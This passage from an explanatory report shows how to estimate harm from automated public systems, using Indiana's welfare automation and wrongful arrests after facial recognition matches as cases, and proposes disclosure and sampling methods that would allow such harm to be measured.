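The estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points (−12% − 3%). If the number of recipients in the automated counties had also grown by 3%, it would have reached 103,000, which is 15,000 more than the actual number.

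This assumes that, without the system, enrolment would have changed by the same percentage in both groups of counties. If a factory closure caused all of the 3% growth in the counties without the system, the true effect is 12,000. Researchers can check whether enrolment changed at the same rate in both groups in earlier years, but even if it did, something other than the system could have made the groups differ later. The estimate also assumes that the system had no effect on the comparison counties. If people moved there to apply in person, they would add to those counties' growth and make the effect look too large.

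Indiana provides a real example, again from before modern AI. In 2006, the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the work of welfare caseworkers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, and IBM then processed applications remotely for two-thirds of the state's counties. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* describes a system with no tolerance for errors, in which applicants had to resubmit all their documents and wait a long time to speak to a call centre.

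Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used linked records on nearly 3 million recipients to estimate how automation affected enrolment. After one year, it had reduced enrolment in food assistance by 15%, in cash assistance by 24% and in Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) by 4%. They attribute the differences between programmes mainly to how burdensome each benefit was to renew.

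Such an estimate is less precise than one would expect from millions of records, because a local recession or a badly run office affects everyone in a county at once. The margin of error therefore depends heavily on the number of counties.

The method also can't identify victims. In the invented example, the state knows it has 88,000 recipients instead of the expected 103,000, but it has no list of the missing 15,000. Some would have stayed enrolled under the old system, and others would have joined for the first time. The 15,000 is a net figure, so if online forms helped 3,000 people enrol who otherwise wouldn't have, the system kept out 18,000.

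Some people missing from the programme may not have been entitled to the benefit, so we cannot assume they are all victims. The state could check a random sample of people who left the programme and estimate how many still qualified. That sample would not include people who never applied, so the state would have to find them through a survey.

### Arrests after false facial recognition matches

People arrested for a crime they did not commit know that something has gone wrong, but they may not know that facial recognition software picked them out. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns similar faces, most or all of which may belong to other people. Between 2020 and 2024, police in Miami ran 2,500 searches that led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. According to an AI Incident Database summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, fewer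 than 7% of defendants learned that police had used the software.

The known cases mostly came to light because a lawyer, campaigner or journalist got involved.

- Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, explain that she learned about the false match only later and that the police had not mentioned it when they applied for a warrant. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which took up her case.
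- Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller than the suspect. Public defenders at the Legal Aid Society showed that he had been elsewhere, according to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio showed that he was not at the bank in Kentucky where somebody had presented a fraudulent cheque. He then sued the detective. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

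All three had strong evidence of innocence. An innocent person who lives near the crime scene, resembles the culprit and was home alone that evening has much less. If a court convicts that person, the case will be recorded as a successful use of the technology.

Even counts of the known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine in the United States as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler named 14, and ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. The ACLU statement also lists the states whose police had made such arrests, but it omits Kentucky, where Osorio was arrested in 2024.

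New York gives some idea of how much a national list could miss. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Yu and Wessler's list includes only one arrest by New York police. If the list also captured one-seventh of cases nationally, its 14 cases would imply a total of 98. But a share based on only seven arrests is so uncertain that the 95% interval for the total runs from about 24 to 3,900. The upper bound is about 160 times the lower, which is too wide for an estimate under the rule Mengesha and colleagues use. Even the upper bound would cover only cases that a body like Legal Aid could recognise.

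Dividing known cases by the number of searches gives only a rough rate so far. Detroit publishes its number of searches, which Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* puts at 100 for 2023. One of those searches led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. One case in 100 searches is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. The count of one is also a minimum, because other victims in Detroit may never have come forward.

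A proper estimate would require police forces to disclose much more.

| What to disclose | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Every search, and who ran it | Exposure |
| Every arrest that followed a match | A sampling frame |
| Notice to the defendant and the court | A chance for victims and their lawyers to recognise the error |
| How each case ended | A first indication of which arrests were mistakes |
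| A random sample of full case files, for independent reviewers | The share of arrests that were wrongful |

Case outcomes alone would not be enough to identify mistaken arrests. In Miami, at least 136 of the arrests had not led to a conviction, but prosecutors drop cases against guilty people too, and some cases may still have been open. Reviewers would also need the original picture, the list of possible matches and the other evidence.

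Some authorities already do parts of this. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a table published by the British government, gives the number of faces seen, alerts, incorrect alerts and arrests for each use of live cameras. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, police scanned 2,038 faces with a single camera and got no alerts, which is compatible with a false alert rate of up to about one in 700 faces. Live scanning of passers-by differs from searching for the face in an old photograph, but police could publish the same kind of table for searches.

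The review could follow the one in New York, where a court-appointed monitor checks whether police stops are constitutional. The monitor's latest review examined a sample of 603 stops (Lane, 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*). Suppose police forces disclosed 5,000 arrests made after facial recognition matches, and reviewers examined 600 of them and found 18 to be wrongful. The estimate for all 5,000 would be 150 wrongful arrests, with a 95% interval of about 95 to 235.

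Records of wrongful arrests are sometimes erased, which protects the innocent person's reputation but also removes the case from the files that reviewers would sample. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for a crime more than 300 miles from his home, and the authorities erased the record of his arrest after prosecutors dropped the charges. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Florida case in which a judge ordered the record erased. Reviewers would therefore have to draw the sample quickly or arrange for anonymous copies of the files to be kept.

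Police search logs would also leave out searches by outsiders. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search. The bank told police in one Maryland county that the match came from facial recognition software, but told police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". None of the three forces would have had a search of its own to disclose, so police would also need to record when an outside tip came from facial recognition.
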